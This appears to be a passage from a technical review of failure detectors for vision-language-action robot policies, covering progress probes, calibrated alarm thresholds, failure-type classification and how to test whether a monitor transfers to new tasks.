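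Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, give the best results on new tasks, with a linear probe on π0.5's backbone and no failures in the training data. The probe predicts the fraction of the task that remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. If $\hat\zeta_t$ is its reading and successful attempts take $\mu_T$ steps on average, the failure score is how far the robot lags behind:

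$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right).$$

They trained on three of six simulated tasks, tested on the other three, and repeated this for all 20 ways of choosing them. The AUROC for complete attempts was 0.900, compared with 0.909 when they trained on all six. In the same test, a detector that flags embeddings unlike those of earlier successes fell from 0.904 to 0.634, presumably because embeddings from a new task look unfamiliar even when the attempt succeeds, whereas progress has the same meaning in every task.

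Part of the 0.900 may come from elapsed time. If successful attempts take 100 steps and the robot gets stuck where the probe outputs 0.5, the score is 0 at step 50, 0.5 at step 100 and 1.0 at step 150, although the embedding has not changed. If failed attempts last longer than successful ones, the score separates them partly by their length.

On a real Franka arm, the progress probe scored 0.81 on new tasks and SAFE's detector scored 0.60, both judged moment by moment. This is the strongest evidence so far that a check on a backbone can transfer on real hardware, but the test had only 20 attempts per task, and Bhardwaj and colleagues had trained the policy itself on all six tasks. For pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26, far worse than guessing, when its training data included the task and 0.84 when it did not. With ten failures per task, single-task results like these can easily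 be noise.

### Promised alarm rates on new tasks

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether promised alarm rates hold when the task changes, in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. Their detector reads a middle layer of the backbone, layer 16 in GR00T N1.7, and averages the tokens of each camera and of the instruction separately. They trained it only on the steps before each failure. Most of their simulated tests used 218 tasks selected from the LIBERO-X benchmark, and Google's Gemini labeled the moment and type of each failure from the videos.

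Learn-then-Test calibration uses both failed and successful attempts. It tests each of 181 candidate thresholds for whether the false-alarm rate is too high or the share of failures caught in time is too low. It keeps only the thresholds that pass, and returns none if they all fail. The thresholds it keeps meet both limits with 90% probability over the choice of calibration attempts. The guarantee of ordinary conformal calibration holds only on average over such choices, so an engineer with an unlucky set of attempts can get a false-alarm rate well above the target.

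The experiment was repeated 14 times with different tasks left out or different calibration data. With a false-alarm target of 20%, ordinary conformal calibration gave an average false-alarm rate of 19.2% on known tasks and 37.2% on new ones, and met the target on new tasks in only three of 14 runs. Learn-then-Test gave a threshold in seven runs. Both of its guarantees held on known tasks in all seven, and its false-alarm guarantee held on new tasks in five.

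That is a clear improvement, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to new tasks. Learn-then-Test set stricter thresholds, which gave 10.4% false alarms on known tasks and left room for the rate to rise. Its results also leave out the runs in which the detector was too weak, and the guarantee here was to catch only 35% of failures before they began. Podolinsky and colleagues state that the formal guarantee requires exchangeable attempts and that the results on new tasks are only empirical.

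Timely detection also weakened on new tasks. The score is the area under the curve of failures caught in time against the false alarm rate, up to a rate of 40%, scaled so that a perfect detector scores 100 and guessing scores about 20. Leaving a complete skill, such as pushing buttons, out of training lowered the score from 67.8 to 39.0. On a real Kinova arm, leaving out one of eight tasks lowered it from 47.6 to 25.8, close to guessing.

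### Naming the type of failure

A detector can recognize that something is going wrong without recognizing what it is. Identifying the failure matters more for a specification of embeddings, because "the gripper has missed the object" describes the world, just as the part's position does. Podolinsky and colleagues also trained their network to name the type of failure, from a list that includes a missed grasp, the wrong object and no progress. They averaged accuracy over the types, so a network could not score well by always naming the most common one. The ranges cover four ways of labelling the training data.

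| Tasks left out | Accuracy on known tasks (%) | Accuracy on new tasks (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks, simulated | 28–39 | 19–26 | 14 |
| New combinations of familiar elements, simulated | 32–37 | 20–30 | 14 |
| A complete skill, simulated | 25–40 | 17–27 | 14 |
| One of eight tasks, real arm | 54–57 | 13–22 | 20 |

On new tasks, the network kept some of its ability in simulation but none on the real arm. Giving it the true moment of failure did not help, as accuracy on new tasks was then 11% to 16%.

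Part of this has an innocent explanation. Failing to close a drawer probably happens almost only in the task "close the drawer", so leaving out that task also removes most examples of that type of failure. The figures are also unstable. When the researchers averaged the results run by run instead of pooling them, accuracy on the new real tasks was 56% to 64%, with a standard deviation of more than 40 points. Neither the pooled nor the averaged results are reliable enough for a supplier to base a promise on.

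### A monitor as a condition of use

A failure detector can still enter a specification, as a limit on when the policy may act. For the robot cell, the requirement might read:

> "The policy shall move the arm only while the failure score is below the supplied threshold. On the listed tasks, the monitor shall interrupt at least 90% of failing attempts before the failure begins, and at most 10% of attempts that would have succeeded."

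An engineer can test this by recording the alarms without acting on them and comparing them with the outcomes. If the policy fails in 1% of attempts and the monitor stops nine in ten of those failures in time, the failure rate drops to 0.1%, provided that stopping is itself safe. If the monitor stopped only the 35% that Podolinsky and colleagues could promise, the rate would be 0.65%.

Guaranteeing a monitor's false-alarm rate on a new task takes far fewer attempts than guaranteeing that it catches failures. Calibrating the false-alarm rate takes about 20 successful attempts, which a working robot produces in an hour. Showing with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 90% of failures takes 29 failures, all caught. A policy that fails once in 100 attempts needs about 2,900 attempts to produce them, nearly as many as the 3,000 that would support a 0.1% failure rate without any monitor.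 The engineer could provoke failures by blocking the camera's view, as Podolinsky and colleagues did to get enough of them, but provoked failures may not be exchangeable with the ones that occur in use.

The value of an alarm also depends on how often the policy fails. If $\pi$ is the share of attempts that fail, $\beta$ the share of failures caught and $\alpha$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) \ge \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

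In the LIBERO-X data about 58% of attempts failed, so a monitor with $\alpha$ = 20% and $\beta$ = 35% could guarantee that 71% of its alarms were genuine. For the cell, with a 1% failure rate and the draft's $\alpha$ = 10% and $\beta$ = 90%, the formula guarantees about 8%. An operator who sees eleven false alarms for every real one may start to ignore the alarms.

None of these guarantees depends on what the embedding means. Conformal calibration would give the same false-alarm rate if the score were a random number, because the proof uses only the ranking of the scores. A guarantee of catching failures does require an informative score, but it still covers alarms and outcomes, not positions in millimetres. A customer who attaches a different action head also changes the failures that the score has to predict. The backbone's supplier could therefore provide the detector's design and training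 code, but the customer would have to supply the attempts.

### What would show that a check transfers

A convincing test would fix the detector and its threshold before running the new tasks, which would be new to both the policy and the detector. It would report false alarms and failures caught in time for each task, because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds and an engineer has to choose one. It would also include a baseline monitor that uses only elapsed time and the motion commands. If the baseline did as well, the embeddings would have added nothing.

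The number of tasks matters more than the number of attempts, because attempts at the same task share whatever makes that task different. If the promised rates hold on all of 59 tasks drawn at random from the tasks a robot may meet, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that they would fail on fewer than 5% of such tasks. The tests of SAFE on LIBERO and on the real arm each left out three tasks. Even if the detector is perfect on all three, the engineer can say with the same confidence only that the rates would fail on fewer than 63% of such tasks.

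Two LIBERO-X splits hold out 43 and 56 tasks, which is nearly enough. But the data contain only about ten attempts per task, too few to tell a false-alarm rate of 10% from one of 20% on any single task.
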